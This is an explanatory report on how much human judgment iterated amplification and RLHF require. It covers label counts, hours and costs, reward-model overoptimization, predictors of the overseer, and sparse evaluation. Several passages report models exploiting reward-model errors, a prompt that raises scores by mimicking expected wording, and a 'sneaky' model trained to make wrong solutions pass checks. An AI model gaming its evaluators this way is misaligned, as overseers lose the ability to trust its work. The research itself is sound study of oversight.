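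More recent projects have used the method's name for something else. Deep Cogito trains its language models with iterated distillation and amplification, according to *Cogito v1 preview*, the description that accompanies one of them. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the model uses extra computation to find better solutions and then learns to produce them by itself. The company compares this to AlphaGo's self-play. The description includes no human who splits questions, so there are no human queries to count.

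In *SAGE-32B* (2026), "distillation and amplification" means training a smaller model on five million examples of a stronger model working through multi-step computer tasks. For each correct step, the developers added three wrong ones, such as booking a flight for a date in the past, and trained the smaller model to recognize them as errors. The smaller model learns from the better answers of an outside model, whereas in the 2018 method the better answers come from H working with copies of X.

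## Label counts in RLHF as a yardstick

The 2018 experiments used a program in place of H, so they couldn't show what the queries would cost if people answered them. RLHF developers have paid people for judgments for years, and many have published their label counts. These counts range from 700 comparisons for a simulated robot to 1.4 million for a chatbot.

### From 700 comparisons to 1.4 million

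For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip with the better behavior. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were less consistent. On Qbert, the program never got past the first level. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment took half an hour to five hours of human time. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, though the researchers had no ready-made score for that behavior.

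Text takes longer to judge. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison. Labelers spent some of that time writing down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguous wording. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the ones the posters had written.

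A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time. The team still sent most comparisons to only one labeler, so that the same labor would cover more of them.

The label count for OpenAI's InstructGPT depends heavily on the unit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs, or 6 to 36 pairs, so the same work counts as 33,000 labels or as 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The larger figures overstate the number of separate judgments because the pairs overlap. If a contractor ranks A above B and B above C, it follows that A ranks above C. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted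 after one pass through the data. Treating each ranking as one training example fixed this.

Anthropic reported about 162,000 comparisons in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In 118,000 of them, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other 44,000, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the worse one. The total excludes comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so people made more judgments than this. Only 22,000 came from the last phase, when Anthropic updated the assistant roughly weekly for about five weeks and had people judge its latest replies.

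Meta collected far more comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), 1,418,091 in total. They arrived in weekly batches and went into five successive versions of the chat model, an average of about 284,000 per version. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two replies and recorded how much better their choice was. Meta gathered fresh comparisons before each new version because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model's outputs change. Christiano's essay on feedback had predicted this problem.

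These totals depend as much on the developer's budget as on what the task requires, so they are not minimums. Reward models kept improving as comparisons were added, which left no obvious place to stop. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 gained little more than three points. Anthropic also found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, and Meta's reward models were still improving when collection stopped.

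### Fewer human labels in 2025 and 2026

Developers now get much of the training signal from sources other than human labels. Programs check the answers to math problems and run tests on code, and models grade a good deal of the rest. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example, used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 model-generated comparisons for harmlessness.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a good example of a recent recipe, trained its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. Humans labeled at least 46,000 of these, about 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from its successor, HelpSteer3. RLHF came first and made the answers less wordy and repetitive. Later stages trained the model on math, code and software engineering with automatically checked rewards. Models also wrote most of the demonstrations. DeepSeek's models generated the answers for a general-purpose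 set of 2.8 million examples, more than 200 times as many as InstructGPT's contractors wrote.

Several projects have used the same human labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained its reward model on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and part of a public collection of users' votes between chatbots. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused that mixture for a new model. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of reward models, used 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which came from HelpSteer3 and had written critiques based on human feedback.

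This differs from Meta's practice of collecting new labels for every version. One reason it can work is that newer reward models are language models that write out an assessment, whereas older ones only output a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which the newer models generalize better, so they may be more accurate on outputs that the human labelers never saw. Fresh labels might still have improved the result.

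*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by replacing the usual reward model with the model in training for tasks that a program can't easily check. The model grades attempts against written criteria and gets better at grading as it trains. DeepSeek says this takes "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't give a number.

Human preferences remain central for some tasks of this kind. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write grading criteria for long research reports, using human preferences as the main reward. Adding rewards for format and for quality as judged by a language model gave the best accuracy, but human preferences alone gave nearly the same accuracy.

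The published counts have therefore fallen from more than a million to tens of thousands, at least in recipes like NVIDIA's. The count for amplification is unlikely to fall as much, because part of the saving comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, and developers don't need amplification for those tasks.

### Summarizing books part by part

The OpenAI book project is the best available evidence on how much human labor amplification needs, because people judged work they could not have checked alone in a reasonable time. The books averaged over 100,000 words and about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It then condensed those summaries into about 20, and two more rounds usually produced a summary of the whole book.

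Wu and colleagues collected about 100,000 labels in total, counting both demonstrations and comparisons. They also timed the work, which few RLHF projects have done in such detail. For a passage at the bottom level:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the passage | 2.5 |
| Write a summary | 4 |
| Compare two summaries | 1.5 |
| One demonstration, including reading | 6.5 |
| One comparison, when labelers did three per passage | 1.8 |

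Across all levels, a demonstration or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes. Without the lower-level summaries, a labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. Thirteen hours is 52 to 78 times as long as 10 to 15 minutes, hence the estimate of "over 50x". In the time that 100,000 labels took, the team could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 books.

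The ratio applies to one summary per reading. Someone who has read a whole book could compare many pairs of summaries. With 50 comparisons per book at five minutes each, the reading adds about 14 minutes to each comparison, for a total of 19. The equivalent comparison in the book project took three to five minutes, so the saving would be about four- to sixfold. That is still worthwhile, though a model would learn less from 50 comparisons about one book than from 50 about different books. The team tried having labelers write several summaries of the same book but found it hard to get distinct ones.

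The project also used a smaller model to compare the two kinds of label on the passages. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and then 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons took a third of the time, so once the model had learned the basics by imitation, training it with reward took less labeling time than training it on more demonstrations.

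For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two labelers read each one. Of the best model's summaries, 5% scored 6 out of 7, matching human-written ones, and just over 15% scored 5. The model's average was well below the human average. It confused characters and missed the main point of some books. One of its summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention the presidency.

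Some of these errors arose because labelers judged the summary of each part separately. They compared each summary with the model's input, which above the bottom level consisted of other summaries. If a lower summary was wrong, a faithful summary of it still got a good mark. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Labelers with access to the original text could catch more such errors. The team liked that idea, but its models couldn't take in enough text at once, and the labelers' job would have become harder.

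Labels were also less useful higher up. Labelers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Once the model could handle whole books, further labels from every level brought no improvement, and the last large model trained on them was worse than its predecessor. The team couldn't explain the drop and didn't rule out a bug. But more training at the bottom level generally improved the summaries one level up. A developer who can collect only a limited number of labels would probably do best to start at the lower levels.

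OpenAI later tried to help human judges in other ways. Jan Leike, who co-managed the book project, describes two attempts in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, people inserted bugs into code and the team trained a critic model to point them out. The critic became much better at finding the planted bugs. People who used it to judge whether a program worked were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

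The second attempt, which Leike calls checkability training, changed the answers instead. A model learned to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much smaller model could verify, while a "sneaky" model produced wrong solutions meant to pass as correct. People who had at most 45 seconds to check each solution became faster and more accurate as training went on, whereas ordinary training for correctness made them less accurate. Faster checking would save human time on every query. However, the training relied on known correct answers, and the model solved fewer problems than it could have if its work hadn't needed to be checkable.

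### The counts in common units

The next table converts the human label counts into hours. Where a project published no timings, the estimate assumes two minutes per comparison, which is close to the figures from both summarization projects. The InstructGPT estimate excludes the demonstrations and assumes that a ranking takes as long as three to eight comparisons.

| Project | Task | Human labels | Hours |
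|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots | 700 comparisons per task | Under 1 |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Atari games | 5,500 comparisons per game | About 5 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of posts | 64,832 comparisons | 2,000 or more |
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | Summaries of books | 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons | 3,000 to 25,000 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Following instructions | 33,000 rankings (200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons) | 3,300 to 8,800 |
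| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Helpful and harmless replies | 162,000 comparisons | 5,400 |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Chat | 1,418,091 comparisons | 47,000 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025 | Chat, before automatically checked training | At least 46,000 comparisons | 1,500 |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | Puzzles, with a program as H | 6,000 to 24,000 calls per task | 100 to 4,000, had people answered |
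| Worked example | Ten rounds of amplification | 500,000 decisions | 8,300 |

The range for the book project is wide because it depends heavily on the mix of demonstrations and comparisons. The low end assumes that every label was a quick comparison at the bottom level, and the high end assumes that every label was a 15-minute demonstration. The range for the 2018 experiments assumes one to ten decisions per call, at a minute each.

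The worked example needs three times as many human decisions as Anthropic's assistant used and about a third as many as *Llama 2* used. That would be expensive, but a company has already paid for more. There were fewer calls in 2018 than labels in any of the language projects, though the comparison may not hold if each call contained several decisions.

This comparison depends on the guess that H must answer 10,000 questions per round. If H had to answer about 28,000, with four subquestions each and ten rounds, the total number of decisions would match Meta's label count. The time per decision matters even more. If each decision took an hour, as expert comparisons did in *GDPval*, 500,000 decisions would take more than ten times as many hours as Meta's labels.

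The OpenAI summarization teams paid labelers by the hour, so cost depends more on time than on the number of labels. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the 8,300 hours in the worked example would cost about $167,000. If every decision took an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour, the total would be $50 million. Neither figure includes recruiting and training people or checking their work, which took Stiennon and colleagues considerable researcher time.

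### Where the comparison breaks down

RLHF labels usually serve one model and perhaps a few updates, while amplification needs new decisions from H in every round, 50,000 of them in the worked example. Each of Anthropic's weekly updates needed only about 4,400 new comparisons, or 3% of the 140,000 already collected, because the older comparisons stayed in the training data and were still useful. If amplification worked the same way, the first round would take 50,000 decisions and each of the other nine about 1,600, for a total of about 64,000 instead of 500,000.

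That is probably too hopeful. A chatbot changes little in a week, and people keep asking it similar things. In amplification, by contrast, X is supposed to move on to harder questions, and its new subanswers also change what H has to respond to. Meta's average of 284,000 comparisons per version shows how many a developer may choose to collect for an update, even when the task stays the same.

The gap in information between a comparison and a decomposition is also wider than the one-bit limit suggests, because labelers make mistakes. Suppose each labeler independently picks the better summary with probability p. Two labelers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. In the Reddit project they agreed 72% of the time, which gives p ≈ 0.83. The information in one such choice is

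$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.35 \text{ bits}.$$

The 64,832 comparisons together come to about 22,700 bits, or 2.8 kilobytes, which is roughly a page of plain text. A few dozen written subquestions would take up as much space.

A few dozen subquestions could not necessarily replace the comparisons. In the book project, 5,000 comparisons improved the model about as much as 5,000 more demonstrations did, even though a demonstration could contain thousands of bits. Much of the information in a written summary is about wording that could easily have been different, and the same must be true of subquestions.

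One written comment can sometimes be worth many comparisons. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) used only 100 human comments on summaries. A model rewrote its summaries using the comments, and the researchers trained it on the best rewrites. Judges preferred its new summaries to human ones 51% of the time, with a margin of error of five points. A model trained on its own original summaries, without any comments, reached 44%, so the comments helped, but most of the performance came from the model's existing ability. How many comparisons one decomposition is worth will depend on how much of the task X can already do.

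RLHF labels also get less informative as the model improves. Meta's reward model for safety predicted the annotators' choice 94% of the time when one reply was significantly better than the other, but only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, when the two were nearly equal. Anthropic also saw accuracy fall when both replies were good. The same problem would arise in later rounds of amplification by reward, when X's attempts at a question are all fairly good and H has to choose between them. Copies of X could help H see the differences, but H would have to read more for each decision.

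## Training a model to predict the overseer

Developers can train a model on a sample of H's decisions and let it make the rest. If a training run needs D decisions and H makes n of them, this cuts H's work by a fraction 1 − n/D. In the worked example, H might make the 50,000 decisions in the first round and leave the other 450,000 to the model, which would cut H's work by 90%.

Using a model to predict H's decisions saves human judgments only if the model keeps deciding as H would. This is hard to ensure because X keeps changing, so the model gets inputs that its training sample didn't cover. And if X is trained to score well on the model's judgments, it learns to exploit the model's mistakes.

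### Predicting decisions or predicting scores

Distillation by imitation uses H', a model that predicts how H would split questions and combine subanswers. Distillation by reward uses a reward model that predicts how H would score X's finished answer. Christiano and colleagues built only H' and left the reward version to later work.

For the transit designs, H' would have to ask about cost, read X's estimate, and decide whether better service for one group of riders justifies the expense. A reward model would read X's whole recommendation and predict H's rating, say seven out of ten. Predicting one number takes less compute than making five decisions. But if the score seems wrong, a person has no subquestions to look through.

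The more important difference is that training X to maximize a score rewards it for any answer that the reward model overrates. If X is instead trained to imitate the answers that H' produces with X's help, it copies the mistakes in them but isn't rewarded for finding more. Developers could have H' ask subquestions about X's answer before scoring it, but X would still be trained to raise that score.

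In the essay on Arbital, Christiano suggested training the evaluator and the question-answering system in parallel. He thought the idea was straightforward but suspected it would be hard to make work well.

### When X's subanswers change

Early in training, X's cost estimate for a transit design may be useless, so H ignores it. Later, X's estimate may be detailed and include a warning that the cost of tunneling is uncertain, and H would want to ask about the tunnels. If H' has trained only on early transcripts, it has learned to ignore cost estimates. Christiano and colleagues continually updated H'. They also used an average of X over about 1,000 training batches to answer subquestions, so that the subanswers changed more gradually. Early tests suggested that this averaging made training more stable.

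H' causes some of the change. If it asks a slightly odd first subquestion, it gets a subanswer that H would never have seen, and H's transcripts contain no example of how to recover. The next subquestion is then likely to be odder. Christiano warns in his essay that imitating people in complex settings may require asking them about the situations the imitator gets into. One way to do this is to have H take over some transcripts that H' has started.

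*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that once a model's outputs have changed, even unlimited labels on its original outputs may not be enough. The argument applies when the reward model can't match human judgment everywhere. Training then makes it most accurate on outputs that are common in the labeled sample, at the expense of rarer ones, some of which may become common later.

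Developers can partly adapt a reward model without asking people for more judgments. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), researchers kept adjusting a reward model to the current model's outputs during training. The model learned faster and did better on a separate test. This method may help a reward model apply known preferences to answers in a new style, but developers can't use it to learn what H thinks about a consideration that no earlier answer raised.

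### When X trains against a reward model

Overoptimization means training a model so hard against a reward model that its answers get worse while their scores keep rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it without paying for human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 comparisons in place of humans. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then trained a language model to get high scores from the smaller models. They used the large model's score as the true measure of how good the answers were.

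They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence expresses how far the language model's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α reflects how much the model gains from training, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The true score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and training past that point makes the answers worse.

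Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the language model producing answers unlike those in the labeled sample. For example, if longer answers in the sample were better, the reward model may learn to favor length, and the language model keeps making its answers longer after the added length has stopped improving them.

More labeled comparisons led to better true scores and less overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

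Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons.

A formula for the number of labels came from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

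$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. They tested the effect of M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the fact that it flattens. It still flattened when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

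According to the formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only about 11%. Cutting the labels tenfold would therefore sacrifice little of the possible gain, provided developers also optimize less, because K should grow in step with log M. If software picks the highest-scoring of n answers, K is about log n − 1 when n is large, so with a tenth as many labels, it should choose among a tenth as many answers. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human labels.

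The answers don't always get worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount but still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. Errors do harm when they favor something X can easily produce more of. In a case from the same paper, a changed prompt raised a model's score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected wording, but the model got no better at identifying defects.

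An accuracy test on a fixed set of answers can easily miss such errors. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by their accuracy on three tests and by the results of optimizing against them. Even for the best test, the rank correlation (1 would mean the same order) was only 0.26 when software picked the highest-scoring answer and 0.37 with reinforcement learning.

### How errors add up over many decisions

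Suppose that H' fills a tree in which every question splits in two, with four levels below the root and one decision per workspace. That makes 31 decisions. If each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{31} \approx 0.73.$$

At 99.9% accuracy it is about 97%. In the ten-level tree with 2.8 million decisions, 99.9% accuracy would still leave about 2,800 errors.

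With distillation, H' makes only about five decisions per question, and at 99% accuracy all five are right 95% of the time. But X learned to give subanswers from earlier decisions by H', so it also learned the errors in them. If every decision and subanswer had to be right, and distillation neither added nor removed errors, accuracy would fall with each level, as it does in a full tree.

H' should be judged by how often it makes a decision bad enough to spoil the answer, rather than by how often it does exactly what H would have done. Labelers comparing Reddit summaries agreed with one another only 72% of the time, so no predictor could match one labeler's choices 99% of the time. Ought warned in 2018 that even if H' only rarely acts when it should have left the decision to a person, those mistakes could cascade into a series of inappropriate actions.

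The calculation is too pessimistic if later steps can catch an error. H' might notice that a cost estimate is ten times that of a comparable project, or that two subanswers contradict each other. Some errors are also too small to matter. If one transit design costs twice as much as the other, a 5% error won't change which is cheaper. Errors can also partly cancel out. If a budget has 100 items of similar size and each estimate is off by about 10% in a random direction, the total is off by only about 1%.

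Errors with a common cause don't cancel out, and H' is likely to make many of them because one model makes all the decisions. If three predictors voted on each decision, and each was wrong 1% of the time independently of the others, the chance of getting all 31 decisions right would rise from 73% to 99%. But three copies of H' with the same blind spot would all make the same wrong decision. Shared errors also tend to cluster, so more than 73% of answers might be free of errors while every answer on one topic failed.

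### How well models predict people

Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* was an early attempt to predict judgments that take people time and research. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Participants estimated the probability that a political statement was true, or that one quantity was smaller than another (for example, that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms). They gave a quick answer after 15 or 30 seconds and could then revise it twice over the next several minutes. The algorithms had to predict the final answer.

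| Method | Error on quantities | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, with few final answers to learn from | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Always predict the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The best algorithm cut the mean squared error by 29% for quantities but only 10% for political statements. It relied on other judgments of the same question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering, so it would be no use on a question that nobody had answered yet. Predicting the true answer with certainty did worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. Knowing the true answer helped when the method allowed for this by predicting the typical human estimate for that answer, which gave an error of about 0.11 on both kinds of question.

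For the third row, the researchers removed the final answers for 97% of the person-question pairs in the training data but kept the quick answers. The error rose only modestly, which suggests that quick judgments could replace many slow ones. But Evans and colleagues considered the dataset seriously flawed, partly because the quick and final answers were too similar.

Language models still struggle to predict how one person differs from another. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict their answers in 19 new studies. Its accuracy was 0.748, where 1 would be perfect and random answers scored 0.629. It scored 0.746 with only basic facts such as age, education and political party, and 0.734 with no personal information. The correlation between predicted and real answers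 across people averaged about 0.20.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' predictions of people's answers to personality questionnaires stayed close to the average answers. A low average error therefore did not show that a model had captured how a person differed from others. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far a model's predictions could reduce the number of human answers needed to estimate an average. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with real answers, they can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². Halving the number of human answers therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.71. In 12 experiments, the median correlation within each experimental condition was 0.028. The highest was 0.26,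 which limits the reduction to about 7%. In one experiment, the model's predictions came fairly close to the average effect of wording a choice differently but gave almost no information about which people would respond unusually. Newer models, including GPT-5.4, did better in some respects but didn't reliably reduce the number of human answers needed.

For amplification, how much these results matter depends on whose judgment H' is supposed to predict. Predicting a typical contractor may be enough if H is a pool of interchangeable contractors, but not if H is a particular planner whose values should decide between the transit designs. The test is also harder than the one H' would face, since H' could learn from thousands of H's decisions on the same kind of task.

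### How often to refresh the predictor

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of refreshing a reward model. Suppose developers use k reward models in succession, each trained on fresh labels, and each covers an equal share of the distance d. If α and β stay the same, the final true score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

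The last term is the gain from refreshing. Going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four. If each reward model needs a full set of new labels, the human work grows in proportion to k, while the gain grows only with the logarithm of k.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, again with a larger reward model in place of the human. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Reward models became more reliable from round to round, but the gains leveled off after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained. Training on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones, so old labels were still useful.

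Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the language model from its original version in each round. Models that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting X would take computation but no human time. If developers don't restart it, a late refresh may not undo the overoptimization.

In the worked example, the savings from H' depend mostly on how many new decisions it needs in each later round. The table assumes that H makes all 50,000 decisions in the first round and that each takes a minute.

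| New decisions by H in each later round | Total decisions by H | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 830 |
| 1,600, in proportion to Anthropic's weekly updates | 64,000 | 1,100 |
| 5,000 | 95,000 | 1,600 |
| 25,000 | 275,000 | 4,600 |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 8,300 |

Refreshes don't have to come once per round. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) discusses methods that weigh the cost of keeping an outdated model against the cost of retraining. Methods that retrain whenever the data shift do so far too often when retraining is expensive, as it is when H has to supply new decisions. In a simple version of this tradeoff, each refresh costs c, and the harm per day from an outdated H' grows by s each day. With T days between refreshes, the average daily cost is

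$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{sT}{2},$$

which is lowest when T = √(2c/s). If H's time becomes four times as expensive, developers should wait twice as long. If H' goes out of date four times as fast, they should refresh it twice as often.

Some warning signs require little human work. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking changes in the distribution of scores, disagreements between graders, and answers that score unusually high but have little independent support. But to measure accuracy directly, H has to check a sample of the decisions that H' makes. With 1,000 checks, a drop from 99% to 97% accuracy is easy to see, because the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 30. A drop from 99.9% to 99.8% would raise it only from one to two. Detecting that drop with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 checks, where the expected number of errors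 rises from 10 to 20.

H' can train on the checked decisions afterward, so the same human work can both check H' and refresh it. With 10,000 checks in each of the nine later rounds, H would make 140,000 decisions in total, which would take about 2,300 hours. The saving would fall from 90% to 72%.

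## Learning when only a few attempts are evaluated

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward after every attempt. A program can supply rewards that fast, but H can't if each evaluation takes hours. In 2016 Christiano described a version in which the model gets a reward for only a small share of its attempts, and called it semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The model is still supposed to do well on all its attempts, including those nobody evaluates.

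Suppose X writes 10,000 recommendations about transit designs and H evaluates 100 of them. X can still learn from the other 9,900 if it has estimates of the missing rewards. The simplest way to get them is to train a reward model on the 100 evaluated attempts. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is the problem of learning from all the attempts when only some are evaluated, and a reward model is one way to solve it. The setting is distinctive because H keeps evaluating new attempts for as long as X trains.

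Christiano built this into ALBA, a 2016 proposal that led to iterated amplification. ALBA trains a series of models, each overseen by an amplified version of the one before. The overseer evaluates many of a new model's early attempts, then evaluates each later attempt with a small probability ε.

If the overseer picks attempts at random and X can't tell which ones, X can't behave well only on those. The sample's average score is also an unbiased estimate of X's overall performance. But random checks find rare faults slowly. If X makes a certain mistake in 1% of its attempts and ε is one in 10,000, X will make a million attempts, on average, before the overseer first sees the mistake.

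### What sparse evaluation costs

Let c be the cost of one evaluation divided by the cost of one attempt. If X makes M attempts, the attempts cost M units and the evaluations cost εMc, for a total of

$$M(1 + \varepsilon c).$$

Evaluation therefore doubles the cost of training when ε = 1/c. An overseer made of ten copies of the model has a c of about 10, so evaluating one attempt in ten doubles the cost. If a human costs 10,000 times as much as the model, having the human evaluate one attempt in 10,000 also doubles the cost.

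Suppose an attempt costs one cent of computing, and an evaluation takes an expert an hour at $100. Ten million attempts cost $100,000, and evaluating one in 10,000 of them costs another $100,000. A thousand of ALBA's early evaluations would add a further $100,000, but that amount would stay the same even if X made a hundred million attempts.

A twofold slowdown is a convenient benchmark rather than a hard limit. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss for developers compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

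The rule shows how many evaluations developers can provide for a given amount of training, but not how many evaluations X needs. Evaluating one in 10,000 attempts means a thousand evaluations if X makes ten million attempts, but only ten if it makes 100,000.

### Whether a few evaluations are enough

In Christiano's argument for sparse evaluation, H's judgment still defines the task, and a simpler measure, such as predicted ridership for the transit designs, serves as a hint. X would mostly follow the hint early in training and shift toward H's judgment as training went on.

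The rare evaluations are supposed to correct the hint. If a design has high ridership but H gives it a low score because it cuts a neighborhood in two, X should learn that ridership isn't the goal. X can then use ridership on the unevaluated attempts, but only as evidence about what H would think of them.

Commenting on this argument in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, Shah (2019) worried that a few evaluations may not contain enough information to identify the true reward. If so, semi-supervised learning would fail even in principle, and amplification would need something else.

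Each human judgment provides little information about the reward. A comparison gives at most one bit, so n comparisons can distinguish at most $2^n$ possible rewards. A score from one to ten gives at most 3.3 bits. A thousand perfect comparisons give at most 125 bytes, about as much as a sentence or two of plain text. At the 0.35 bits per comparison estimated earlier for the Reddit labelers, a thousand comparisons give only 44 bytes, which is too little to explain what makes a good transit system to someone who knows nothing about human affairs.

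A pretrained language model has learned about construction costs, noise and fares, so the labels are needed only to identify the right goal among those it can already represent. If pretraining has narrowed the possibilities to a million equally likely rewards, selecting one takes about 20 bits, which is 20 perfect comparisons or about 57 noisy ones.

The same calculation works for H's priorities. Suppose H's verdict depends on ten considerations, and X needs to know which of eight levels each consideration's weight falls in. That requires 30 bits, or about 86 noisy comparisons.

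These figures are minimums, reached only if each comparison rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Comparisons between randomly chosen attempts do much worse, because one attempt is often better by any reasonable standard, so the answer rules out almost nothing.

Evaluations also can't distinguish two goals that agree on every evaluated attempt. X might learn "designs that H approves of after an hour's reading" instead of "designs that serve the city well". If the two differ on one attempt in a thousand, 1,000 random evaluations have a 37% chance of including no such attempt, and 3,000 have a 5% chance. X may then produce more such attempts, as it does when it exploits errors in a reward model. Later evaluations would be more likely to reveal the difference, but by then X would already have learned from the wrong goal.

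So the reply to Shah's objection works for goals that the model already understands and that differ visibly in ordinary cases. It is weaker when H's judgment depends on something new, which might happen in later rounds, when X raises considerations that no person has written about.

### Experiments with few evaluations

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much of the benefit of full evaluation remains when evaluations are scarce. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model served as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores used on the order of 100,000 evaluations and raised the scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans.

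Ye and Benton then had a copy of the small model do the grading, with occasional help from the expert. The table shows how much of the original gain each method recovered.

| Task | How the small model learned to grade | Expert evaluations | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Given only the expert's instructions | Used only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Stories | Given a written rubric | 50 times fewer | Up to 35% |
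| Stories | Trained on the expert's written feedback | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80% |
| Stories | Trained on more of the same feedback | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Plans | Given only the expert's instructions | Used only to decide when to stop | 39% |
| Plans | Given a written rubric | 30 times fewer | About 35% |
| Plans | Trained on the expert's written feedback | 10 times fewer | 100% |

The rows without a rubric or training show roughly how well each model already understood the task. Haiku, the more capable model, recovered 39% of the gain without learning anything from the expert, and a rubric didn't improve on that. This fits the idea that a better model needs less explanation. But neither model recovered more than about two fifths of the gain without training on thousands of evaluations, so the evaluations seem to have done more than select a concept the model already had.

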